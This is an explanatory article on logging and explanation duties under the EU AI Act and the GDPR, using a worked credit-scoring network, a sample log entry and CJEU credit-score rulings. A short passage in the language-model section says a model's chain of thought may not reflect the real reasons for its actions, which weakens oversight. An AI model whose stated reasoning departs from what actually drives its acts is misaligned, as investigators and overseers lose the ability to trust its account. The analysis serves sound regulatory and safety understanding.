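# Traceability and explainability under the EU AI Act, and why a neural network's action in an incident is hard to reconstruct

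## What the AI Act covers and how a neural network decides

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, leaves most systems unregulated, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, credit scoring and the safety parts of medical devices. High-risk systems will have to log what they do (Article 12), and people affected by many of the resulting decisions can ask for an explanation (Article 86). Many of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from large tables of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. It can be hard to find out why a neural network did something harmful.

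In one invented case, a bank turns down a loan because a scoring program gave the applicant a low score. In another, a car with automatic braking fails to brake and hits a cyclist. The applicant and the cyclist will both ask why, and "why" covers four questions.

- What happened? At the bank this means which version of the program scored the application, on what data, and where the cut-off lay. For the car it means the camera images, the speed and the signals that went to the brakes. Good records answer this question, and traceability is the ability to follow them.
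- How does the system work in general? Here the answer is about what the program takes in, what its makers built it to do, how often it is wrong and in what conditions.
- What caused this act? Perhaps the applicant's debts sank the application, or perhaps it was a mistyped address. Perhaps low sun hid the cyclist from the camera, or perhaps the program had the cyclist in view and took the shape for a road sign.
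- Would it happen again? The same application might get the same score tomorrow and a different one after the next update.

Answering one of these questions doesn't guarantee an answer to another. A bank can have a complete record of a refusal without knowing what produced the score. An engineer can reproduce the car's failure to detect the cyclist a hundred times in simulation and still not know what in the image caused it. In explaining why the law is needed, the European Commission, which proposed the Act, says "it is often not possible to find out why" an AI system took a particular decision or action, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged.

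### Who has duties, and for which systems

The Act defines an AI system in *Article 3* (European Commission) as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A bank's fixed rule that turns away everyone under 18 doesn't meet this definition because it infers nothing. The European Commission notes in *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* that not every automated decision program falls under the Act.

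The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the bank bought its scoring program from a software company, that company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own program and uses it under its own name is both. The distinction matters after an incident because the provider usually knows how the program was developed and the deployer knows what it did during the incident.

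The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. One is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education, policing and migration. Point 5(b) of the list, as given in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), covers systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. Annex III systems can be exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for someone else's assessment. A provider who uses this exemption must document the reasoning before the system goes on the market, and must register the system. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, which in EU data protection law means using personal data automatically to evaluate things about a person,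 such as their economic situation. Personal credit scoring very likely fits that definition.

An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws. This applies if the system is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

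The Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the new wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A part that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

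### Cars, aircraft and machines

Most of the Act does not apply to cars, even though automatic braking is plainly a safety component. Section A of Annex I lists the laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to these products, though the Commission may reduce those duties where a product law already gives equal protection. Section B includes the transport laws listed in Pliauskaite's *EU AI Act regulatory intersections*, which cover motor vehicles, civil aviation, railways, tractors and motorcycles. For high-risk systems in Section B products, Article 2(2) excludes nearly all of the Act. The exceptions are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with dates and reviews. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, can also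 apply, but only once the product law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

That list omits record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, which are supposed to be added indirectly through the vehicle and aviation laws. The Act requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. Recital 27 of the Omnibus states that the laws will include matching requirements "in due course", but gives no date. So an investigator of the cyclist's accident would start with vehicle law, but would look to the AI Act if the same kind of network had failed inside a surgical robot.

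The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Act no longer covers factory robots directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements matching the Act's to the machinery law, including those on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### When the duties begin

None of the Act's record-keeping duties apply yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the dates in Article 113 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The new timetable was still in place in late November 2026, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was consulting on a form that some deployers must use from 2 December 2027.

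According to Recital 40 of the Omnibus, the legislature delayed the rules because standards, guidance and the national enforcement authorities were late, and it judged that starting on time would have raised costs too far. A harmonised standard is a technical specification, and the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in preparation. A provider designing a logging system at that point had no harmonised standard to follow.

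The start dates may never matter for systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Recital 39 supports a generous reading of this rule, under which the provider may keep selling units of the same design with no new obligations once a single unit of that type and model is lawfully on the market. Holistic AI points out in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* that recitals are not binding on their own, although courts interpret the articles in light of them.

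Suppose the bank's scoring program first went on sale in November 2027 and its design has not significantly changed since. If it refused someone a loan in 2030, the high-risk rules would not apply to it, though they would apply to a rival bank's program that went on sale a few months later. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not significantly changed.

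### From inputs to an output

A neural network does arithmetic, and for a small enough network that arithmetic can be written out on paper. Suppose the bank's network takes three inputs for each applicant, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1: income, existing debt, and time in the current job. Our applicant's inputs are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2.

The inputs go to a layer of units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies every input by a number of its own, a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. In symbols,

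$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b),$$

where the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s the weights and $b$ the bias. A common choice of $f$ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result, $a$, is the unit's activation.

Say there are two such units, both with a bias of zero. Unit A has weights 2, −1 and 1, so its activation is 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.3. Unit B has weights −1, 2 and −0.5, so its activation is −0.4 + 1.4 − 0.1 = 0.9. A last unit combines the two with weights 3 and −2 and a bias of 0.5, which gives 0.9 − 1.8 + 0.5 = −0.4. The function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts this to a number between 0 and 1, here 0.40, which is the network's estimate of the chance that the applicant repays. If the bank lends only when the estimate is above 0.5, it refuses the loan. With a debt of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the output would have been 0.57 and the bank would have made the loan.

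The network in the car works the same way with far more numbers. Its inputs are the brightness values of the pixels in a camera image. Its output might be the probability that something is in the road, and the car brakes when that probability exceeds some threshold. In the toy network, we can tell that unit B more or less measures debt. Large networks have millions or billions of weights in many layers, and their units have no labels saying what they measure.

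The weights come from training. The developer starts with random ones and runs the network on past loans whose outcome is known. A formula called the loss measures how far each estimate was from the truth, and calculus shows which way to move each weight to make the loss smaller:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with $L$ the loss and $\eta$ a small step size. If our applicant had been one of those past borrowers, and had in fact repaid, the estimate of 0.40 was too low. With a standard loss and a step size of 0.1, the last unit's weight of 3 would rise to about 3.02, and the other weights would shift a little too. Training repeats this over many examples, often millions. Article 3 contains the same idea in legal dress: training data is data for "fitting" a system's "learnable parameters", which here means its weights and biases. Nobody at the bank or the software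 company picked the final value of any weight, so asking the developers why a weight is 3.02 gets you no further than the training data and the procedure.

The weights stay the same from one applicant to the next until someone updates the system, and the provider can keep the file that stores them. Activations belong to a single input and are gone once the system produces its output, unless someone saved them. An investigator can also compute them again if someone saved the input and the exact version of the weights.

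### Language models and agents

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes text as its input. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The output is a score for every token that could come next. To turn scores $z_i$ into probabilities, the software uses

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

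where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. If three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0, then at $T=1$ their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%; at $T=0.5$ the favourite rises to 87%. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one. This random picking is called sampling. At $T=1$ the runner-up in the example would win about one run in four, and every later token would then build on a different text.

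The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, those rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules apply when someone builds such a model into a system for a purpose such as ranking job applicants.

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands in its output, such as opening a file, searching the web or sending a payment. The software then adds the results to the text that the model reads next. This loop may repeat hundreds of times with no person watching, and a token chosen by chance near the start can lead the agent to delete a database later.

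Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The model generates this text the same way as the rest of its output, by sampling one token at a time, and nothing in that process forces the text to match the computation that produced the act. An incident investigator therefore can't assume that the chain of thought gives the real reasons for the act, even though it reads like an account of them written just beforehand.

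## Traceability: what must be recorded

The Act's main rule on records is Article 12, and it is short. In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the system must be able to record events relevant for three purposes:

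- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may lead to a substantial modification (roughly, a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or the intended purpose);
- post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows how the system performs after sale;
- monitoring by the deployer while the system is in use.

Article 12 doesn't specify which data most systems must log. For a credit scorer, it doesn't mention the applicant's data, the score, the cut-off or the program version, so the provider has to work out which of these serve the three purposes. The Act doesn't define "traceability" or "event" either. The Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, added only two definitions to Article 3, both about company size.

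Remote biometric identification systems are the exception. They recognise people at a distance without their active involvement, for instance by comparing faces in a station with a police watchlist. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, the log need not include that person's image, because there was no match. The log also need not include the model version or how similar two faces had to be for the system to report a match.

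### Documents and logs

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents and is much more specific than Article 12. The provider must describe the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, its general logic, the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. The documentation also covers where the training data came from, how the provider selected and labelled it, signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups of people, and the provider's changes to the system over its life.

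An investigator at the bank could learn from this file which past loans the software company used for training and how often the program rejects people who would have repaid. The file would contain nothing about any single applicant. Annex IV mostly requires descriptions and does not list a copy of the weights, so a provider could hold complete documentation for a version of the network that nobody can run any more.

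The retention periods for documents and logs are far apart.

| Record | Who keeps it | For how long | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service | 11 and 18 |
| Logs under the provider's control | Provider | A period appropriate to the intended purpose, at least six months | 19 |
| Logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | A period appropriate to the intended purpose, at least six months | 26(6) |

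Other laws can change the six-month minimum, and Article 19 mentions data protection law in particular. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires, so the bank would look to that law for its retention period. An employer has no such rule. Suppose a woman learns two years after a rejection that the screening program had been marking women down. The documentation should still exist, but if the employer had reasonably settled on six months, it could have lawfully deleted the log of her application long before.

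The duty to keep logs also binds providers and deployers only to the extent that "such logs are under their control". DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act* reproduces this wording for providers, and Article 26(6) repeats it for deployers. If the scoring program runs on the bank's own servers, the bank has the logs and the software company may have none. If the company runs the program as an online service, the company may have the logs and the bank none. Neither article requires one of them to send the other a copy.

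Under Article 21, a provider that receives a reasoned request from a competent authority must hand over the documentation needed to demonstrate compliance and give access to the logs it controls. Deployers have a more general duty, in Article 26(12), to cooperate with the authorities. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, go through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. The amended Article 77 requires that regulator to request the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. Article 21 does not give the refused applicant access to logs.

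The Omnibus left Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 and 26(6) and Annex IV unchanged. In Article 11, it extended the option of supplying the Annex IV information on a simplified form to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The Commission's power to reduce duties for products such as medical devices could lead to larger changes. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include every provider duty in the table but not the deployer's duty to keep logs.

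### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It defines traceability broadly, as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history", a definition taken from the quality-management standard EN 18286. BSI, the British standards body, published its edition of EN 18286 in July 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*).

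A note in the draft narrows the term for Article 12. Traceability there means the ability to reconstruct, from the logs, enough of how the system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If the bank's logs show that the approved version of the scorer was assessing consumer loans, as intended, they could pass this test even if no one can say why a particular applicant scored 0.40.

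Under the draft, the provider sets the level of traceability by following a procedure. The provider identifies possible hazardous situations, and a table links their characteristics to extra logging requirements. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. If a program misses a tumour on a scan, the patient may not find out for two years, so keeping the logs for six months would not be enough under the draft.

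As for what to log, the draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and it also counts an expected change that fails to happen. A hospital monitor that should have sounded an alarm and stayed silent has therefore produced an event. Other examples in the draft include changes in sensor readings, in the accuracy of predictions, in security status and in data quality. It groups the events to log by purpose:

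- events that help to analyse hazardous situations;
- signs of a possible substantial modification;
- events for post-market monitoring;
- events that help the deployer to monitor the system.

Providers must also keep reassessing which events belong in the log.

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, is more technical, and the European draft refers to it for some of its requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version circulated for voting in November 2025, describes what a log entry can contain: a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and an indication of severity. It also lists what should trigger an entry. Some triggers come from ordinary operation, such as a user's request or an unusual input. Others come from human oversight or from automated checks, such as those for bias or drift (a gradual change in how the model performs). The provider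 has to explain and justify in the technical documentation how it chose which events to log. According to the draft's introduction, this choice is hard because developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running".

Neither draft is finished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in early June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, at which national bodies vote and comment. A 12-week ballot on the European draft opened on 28 May, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue. The planned publication dates are 30 May 2027 for the European standard and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international one. If both are published on time, a provider of a credit scorer will have about six months to build its logging around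 them before 2 December 2027. Providers that follow the European standard will be presumed compliant only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

### One refusal in a log

Suppose the bank's three-input network from the previous section is on the market and in use in March 2028. A careful provider might have it write an entry like this for the refused applicant:

```
timestamp       2028-03-14T10:42:07.318+01:00
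source          credit-scorer / server 4
event           inference
application     7F31-0C92
model_version   3.2.1
weights_hash    9f2c...e41b
input_raw       income 28000 EUR; debt 35000 EUR; time in job 2 years
input_scaled    0.4; 0.7; 0.2
output          0.401
threshold       0.500
decision        refuse
reviewed_by     none
severity        info
```

The overall structure follows the ISO/IEC draft. Including the version number and the hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file of weights, is good engineering practice. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each inference to help find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, and giving each training run a unique identifier so that the provider can reconstruct how a model was produced. Article 12 names none of these fields. If another provider saved only the time, the application number and the word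 "refuse", a regulator would have to argue that the record was too thin to meet the article's three purposes.

| Question | Does the entry answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which version scored the application, and when? | Yes |
| What data did it receive, and where was the cut-off? | Yes |
| Did anyone check the refusal? | Partly: the log contains no review |
| Did the applicant really owe €35,000? | No |
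| How often does the program refuse people who would have repaid? | No, but the technical documentation should cover it |
| Why did these inputs produce 0.401? | No |
| Would the same application fail again? | Only together with a copy of the weights |

If the applicant owed €30,000, the scaled debt value should have been 0.6 and the bank would have made the loan. The entry alone doesn't reveal the error, but it preserves the number the program used, so someone can find the error by comparing that number with the applicant's bank statements. Nobody could make that comparison with the thin record.

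The hash lets an investigator confirm that a stored file of weights is the one that scored the application, but nobody can rebuild the file from the hash. She can therefore repeat the calculation only if the provider has kept version 3.2.1. Even then, in a network with millions of weights, she couldn't tell from the complete arithmetic why the score came out low.

### The people around the system

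The entry's weakest line is probably "reviewed_by". If it had contained "officer 118", it would show that a loan officer's account was attached to the refusal, but not whether she read the application or had the authority to reverse the decision.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, addresses such gaps. It argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are "conformance-insufficient", because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. It proposes a minimum set of further records, including when authority passes between person and system, the system's intended and actual roles, when a person exercised oversight, how misunderstandings arose and were corrected, and who owned the final decision.

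The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy, and the tribunal held the airline responsible. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but not what role the airline had given it or whether anyone was responsible for checking its answers.

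The argument is open to challenge as a reading of Article 12. The article concerns the traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", and it explicitly requires a record of the people involved only for remote biometric identification. A provider could infer that the legislature chose not to require such records for other systems. The draft standards also close part of the gap, since ISO/IEC 24970 includes human oversight among its triggers and gives a user's override as an example of an event. That would capture an officer who reversed a refusal, but the extra records would help to spot one who clicked through two hundred refusals without reading them, which is harder. An invented workflow and one court case can illustrate the gap but can't show how common it is.

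Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, makes a more formal argument, that a log can satisfy the recording duty and still be unable to support a legal finding. It concerns yes-or-no findings about specific events, such as whether a human could have intervened. A record answers such a question only if some procedure can take the record as its input and reliably return the right answer. In symbols, for a record $E$ and a finding $D$ there must be a function $f$ with

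$$f(E) = D$$

in every case within the question's scope.

Suppose two banks log the same entry for a refusal, but at one an officer had an hour to stop the letter, while at the other the software sent it within a second. Because the entries match, any $f$ must return the same answer for both banks, and that answer is wrong for one of them. More entries of the same kind don't help. The record has to contain what distinguishes the two cases. Janssen divides this into a typing, which is a label that ties an event to a legal category, and a relation between events, such as who held authority at that moment.

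Janssen's main example involves two AI agents in one firm. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a merger, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows one permitted reading and one permitted message. The legal question is whether information from the documents ended up in the message, which a list of permitted actions can't show.

The argument holds partly because Janssen assumes a bare log without the missing facts. Real investigators also have staff rotas, access-rights databases and witnesses. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the records companies keep already contain the labels and relations, and plans an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would decide the same cases, one with a plain action log, another with added information about where data came from, and a third with both relations and legal labels. If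 the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would fail or prove trivial. The July 2026 version of the work has no results. A record can also meet the criterion and still be wrong, because someone can label it falsely. Janssen rests the legal case more on Article 14, on human oversight, and doesn't claim that Article 12 itself requires such records.

### Reasons to log less

Each additional field in a log increases the privacy risk. The sample entry contains a person's income and debts, so a bank that keeps millions of such entries has built a second database of its customers' finances that someone could steal or misuse. The Act leaves EU data protection law in force, including its rule that organisations should not hold more personal data than they need, or for longer than they need it. Under the ISO/IEC draft, organisations can strip identifying details from logs, but an entry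 that nobody can link to an applicant is of little use when that applicant complains. The bank can keep a key that links the two, but this brings back part of the risk. Recording human behaviour also creates a staff monitoring problem, because a log precise enough to show that one officer never reads the files also records how long every officer spends on each file.

ISO/IEC acknowledge that logging can also slow a system down and take up a lot of storage. The loan entry is a few hundred bytes, but a language model's log could be much larger if it includes the internal activations as well as the text. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers passing between them, at two bytes each, would produce about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a thousand-token answer. Keeping the exact text and the weights, so that someone can recompute the activations later, takes far less storage.

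Providers also worry about trade secrets, because a competitor with enough inputs and scores could train an imitation of the bank's network. To limit who sees the material, Article 78 of the Act binds authorities to confidentiality. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German electrical engineering association's summary of the drafts, adds that third parties should get logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

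Article 12 already allows for proportionality with the words "appropriate to the intended purpose". The Omnibus reinforces this for smaller companies by letting them scale their quality-management systems to their size, provided they still meet the rigour that compliance requires. A small firm selling a tool that sorts job applications can't be expected to keep logs on the scale of a large bank.

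These objections are strongest against storing everything about everyone. They are much weaker against storing the version number, the hash and the threshold in the sample entry, which take up almost no space and contain nothing about the applicant. The input values are the difficult case, because the €35,000 of debt is both the figure most likely to reveal a mistake and the one with the strongest privacy reason for deletion.

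## Explainability: what must be explained, and to whom

In the sample log entry, the refused loan applicant scored 0.401. Three articles of the Act deal with understanding such a score: Article 13 for the deployer, Article 14 for whoever oversees the system, and Article 86 for the person the decision affects.

Under Article 13, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. A loan officer who sees 0.401 on a screen needs to know that it is an estimated chance of repayment, that the bank lends above 0.5, and that the estimates are poor for, say, people who have just changed jobs. The instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its outputs, but only "where applicable", which seems to let a provider sell a system that cannot help explain them at all.

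Under Article 14, which concerns human oversight, the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when they are starting to trust it too readily, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. An officer can do all of this without knowing what any unit in the network computes, but she needs a sense of when the score is likely to be wrong and the authority to act on that sense.

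Neither article gives the applicant anything directly, but the bank can pass on only what it knows, and much of that comes from the provider. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) makes this point about hiring software built on another company's language model. If the model's maker tells the software company little, the employer struggles to oversee the system and has less to tell the job applicant.

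### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The right to an explanation entered the Act late in the drafting, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring. The current text of the Act's main paragraph on this right, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, is one long sentence, and almost every phrase in it narrows or widens the right.

The right belongs to anyone affected by a decision that the deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of the system. It applies even when a human makes the decision, as long as the output mattered. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a consumer manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for Austria's social affairs ministry, interprets this to mean that the output must have played more than a subordinate role. An employer who rejects someone on the program's recommendation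 owes an explanation, but an employer who used software only to file the applications does not.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, on critical infrastructure. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, so neither a patient injured by a surgical robot nor the cyclist hit by the car has this right.

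The decision must also have legal effects, or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way "that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this test is partly subjective, the Austrian manual advises people to state in their request how the decision has harmed them.

Affected people must address their request for an explanation to the deployer. A loan applicant, for example, asks the bank, and has no claim under Article 86 against the company that wrote the program. The article sets no deadline for the reply. The manual recommends answering within a month, free of charge. It also concludes that companies must tell people the right exists, because people can't use a right they don't know about. The Act requires less. Under Article 26(11), deployers must inform people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

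The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and has two parts. One is the AI system's role in the procedure, including whether it scored, ranked or recommended, whether a person looked at the result, and whether that person could have changed it. The bank could answer most of this from its log, where the line "reviewed_by none" indicates that nobody reviewed the result.

The other part, "the main elements of the decision taken", is vaguer. The decision is the bank's refusal, and its main elements might be only a low score and a cut-off of 0.5. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center interprets the phrase much more broadly in its manual. It says the applicant should learn the main criteria, the data about them that the system used, how much each criterion influenced the result, and roughly how the algorithm works, but not its code. The manual isn't binding, and no court has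 yet confirmed that interpretation.

Other EU or national law may restrict the right, and it applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides it for many people.

### Did the GDPR already contain this right?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

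None of these provisions contains the word "explanation". It appears only in Recital 71, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Lawyers and computer scientists have argued about the omission for years. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave no right to have a particular decision explained. In their view, the legislature had put that right in the recital and kept it out of the binding list of safeguards. They took "the logic involved" to mean how a system works in general, which an organisation could describe before it had made any decisions.

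The opposing argument is that a right to challenge a decision implies a right to learn the reasons for it, because someone who doesn't know why a bank turned them down can hardly argue that it was wrong to. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) takes this view. Even if that is correct, the right is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out. A bank could try to escape Article 22 by having an officer click "confirm".

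The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled much of this in two cases about credit scores.

### SCHUFA: who makes the decision?

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. In the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

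If that was right, she could not get the information from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to tell her anything more because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court that referred the case had pointed out this gap.

The Court of Justice closed it on 7 December 2023. Calculating the score is itself an automated decision, it held, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract, in the wording the National Law Review quotes. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

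Article 86 of the AI Act could reopen the gap. It covers a decision "taken by the deployer", but when a credit bureau runs an AI system and sells the scores to a bank, the bureau is the deployer and the bank takes the decision. Read narrowly, the article would cover neither. The Austrian manual avoids this result by counting the calculation of a score for a loan application as a decision, much as the Court did under the GDPR.

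### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation?

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that the firm had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to hand over.

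The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, and its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. People are entitled to an explanation of the decision in their own case, which goes beyond the general description that Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR required.

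The Court also ruled that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that a full description of every step would not be enough either, because the person has to be able to check whether the data were accurate and lawfully processed.

The bank's toy network, for example, has only eleven numbers (eight weights and three biases), but few applicants would understand the decision any better if the bank sent them all eleven and the formula. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The bank could easily tell the applicant that, with the other inputs unchanged, it would have made the loan if their debts had been below about €32,100 instead of €35,000. Such counterfactual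 explanations are short, and this one would prompt an applicant who owes only €30,000 to notice that the bank had used the wrong figure. It is not the only one available, though, because an income above €31,500 instead of €28,000 would also have been enough.

The Court held that a company can't refuse access simply because the information is a trade secret, and that national law can't exclude access as a rule on that ground. The company need not give the secret directly to the customer, but it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

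National courts are still working out how much detail this requires. In *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, Rijo (2026) reported in October that the court had rejected SCHUFA's blanket appeal to trade secrecy and held that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. The court sent four of the cases back to Dresden for a rehearing.

### Where the two laws overlap

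Because Article 86 gives way where EU law already provides the same right, it matters where the GDPR stops.

| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The deployer | The controller, which decides why and how to process the personal data |
| Human involvement | A person may take the decision if the output mattered | The decision must be solely automated, but a score can count as one |
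| Systems covered | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Any system that processes personal data |
| What the person learns | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |

Article 86 therefore matters most where a person took the decision with real help from a machine. BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, accepts in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's explanation does. But it argues that the Court's reasoning should also apply to Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both explanations are meant to help people use their other rights. BEUC says an Article 86 explanation must be good enough to reveal a possible breach of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so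 that the person can complain to a market surveillance authority.

That standard is demanding, and it comes from a consumer campaign group. The shared vocabulary gives it some support, but the Court was interpreting "the logic involved", a phrase that Article 86 doesn't contain. Lawyers disagree about where one right ends and the other begins, so the Austrian manual advises people to claim both in the same letter.

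### The Court of Justice and Article 86

The Court does not appear to have interpreted Article 86 yet, although a court in Sofia has tried repeatedly to make it do so.

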